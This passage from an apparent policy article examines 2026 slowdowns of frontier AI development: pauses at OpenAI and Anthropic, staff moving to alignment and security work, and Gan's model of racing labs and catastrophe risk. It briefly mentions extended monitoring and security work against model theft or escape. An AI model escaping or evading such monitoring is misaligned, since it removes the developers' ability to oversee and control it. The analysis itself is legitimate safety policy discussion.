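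These rules address the problem that companies can use the same AI agents for both kinds of research. If a stronger model appears every six months, alignment researchers could have the better agents largely to themselves for a third to half of the time. How much this would reduce the danger is uncertain. Gan tested a much longer lag, enough to delay development by a year, under ten sets of assumptions about safety research. The effect ranged from raising the chance of a catastrophe by 12 percentage points to lowering it by 36.

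Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI replied to Amodei within hours. They proposed a flexible limit on how far AI may exceed human intelligence. Companies could raise the limit step by step as they proved that their safeguards were good enough, so progress in safety would determine the schedule. But UA.News notes that Altman and Brockman did not say what part the government should play or what would happen to a company that broke the rules.

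### What the laboratories did with their pauses

As part of its August slowdown, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on models intended for release. According to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas*, the company used the time to secure its research environments and extend its monitoring. It kept its largest planned training run on hold for longer.

Anthropic's pause went further in moving staff to safety work. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) reports that the company postponed pretraining its next flagship model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. Dozens of engineers had already moved from capability work to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, and more than 100 other employees were following. Amodei said no incident had caused the delay and that Anthropic would extend it if safety had not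 improved enough by January. Smaller research projects continued and will make up for some of the lost time.

If 150 people move, they will do about 17 person-years of work in six weeks, very little beside the 3,000 or more that the field has accumulated. If they stay for a year, they will contribute 150 person-years, a quarter of what the roughly 600 full-time technical researchers counted in 2025 would do in that time. The transfer could therefore achieve much more than the pause itself. However, some of these people are working on security, and UA.News reports that Anthropic has also fixed more than 18,000 internal vulnerabilities. This work helps protect against theft or escape, but it is not alignment research.

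As a rough estimate under Gan's assumptions, a laboratory that paused all capability research for six weeks would cut later hazard by about 6% if safety research got no compute, and by about 23% if safety research got all the compute that capability research had used. Anthropic stopped only part of its capability research, and its announcement doesn't show what it did with the freed compute.

### If rivals keep going

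The most common objection to a slowdown is that competitors will carry on. In PYMNTS's *Experts Say Potential Frontier AI Slowdown Won’t Slow Adoption*, the business executive Minyang Jiang says that pulling back would give an advantage to whoever continues.

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, supports part of this objection. Each laboratory gains from arriving first but bears only part of the danger it creates. In the scenario, three racing laboratories finish in 18 months, whereas a rule that maximises their joint benefit would extend development to 69 months and lower the chance of a catastrophe from 75% to about 4%. A laboratory that slows down alone achieves much less than a common rule would, because the others slow down only part of the way. Gan set the strength of competition to reproduce the assumed racing speed, so the gap between 18 and 69 months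 is another illustration.

More money for safety does not solve this. In Gan's model, the chance of a catastrophe was still about 54% when every laboratory had to put 25% of its compute into safety but remained free to race. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six companies signed in September 2026, likewise provides for safety controls and audits but does not limit how fast companies develop AI.

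Companies may not be able to agree on a limit by themselves, because such an agreement between competitors could break antitrust law. UA.News reports that OpenAI asked members of Congress whether a joint slowdown would be legal. A law that bound every American developer would avoid this problem, but it would not bind their foreign rivals.

Slowing American AI development may reduce the United States' lead over China less than people assume, because Chinese laboratories would have less to copy. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that these laboratories are six to seven months behind, and would be 13 to 14 months behind if they could not learn from American models and methods. It concludes that limits on compute or automated research would shrink the American lead but probably not eliminate it.

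ChinaTalk also considers making American companies hold back finished models for longer. This might preserve the American lead, since Chinese developers would have to wait longer to learn from new models. But it would not slow capability research inside the American laboratories, so they would remain exposed to dangers that arise before release.

Others doubt the companies' motives. PYMNTS quotes Maya Mikhailov, who runs an AI company, as saying that laboratories can save billions by training fewer models and that most business customers don't use the newest ones. Rules could also hurt the laboratories' cheaper competitors. Outsiders therefore have good reason to check where the freed resources go. But a pause could still be useful, because a company can profit from a decision that also makes people safer.

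### Pauses that achieve nothing

A slowdown can also waste the time it gains. Bostrom warns that if a pause comes too early, people may decide it was pointless and refuse a later one that would have helped more. Badly designed rules could keep researchers busy with paperwork. Work might move to military projects or to less careful countries, and a pause meant to be short might become permanent.

Chips and algorithms may keep improving during a pause, so capability may jump when it ends. Gan finds that this need not increase the danger. Even when Gan assumes that safety research achieves nothing, a 12-month pause at the start lowers the chance of a catastrophe by almost 5 percentage points, because the laboratory later has more compute and spends less time at each dangerous level. The same pause raises the risk if it begins after month 12.8, because the model people have during the pause is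 already too dangerous.

This result rests on the assumption that the speed of an advance does not affect how dangerous it is. If rapid advances are more dangerous, for instance because nobody has time to test one model before the next arrives, catching up after the pause could add more risk than the pause removed. Developers could reduce that risk by limiting the speed of development after a pause as well as during it.
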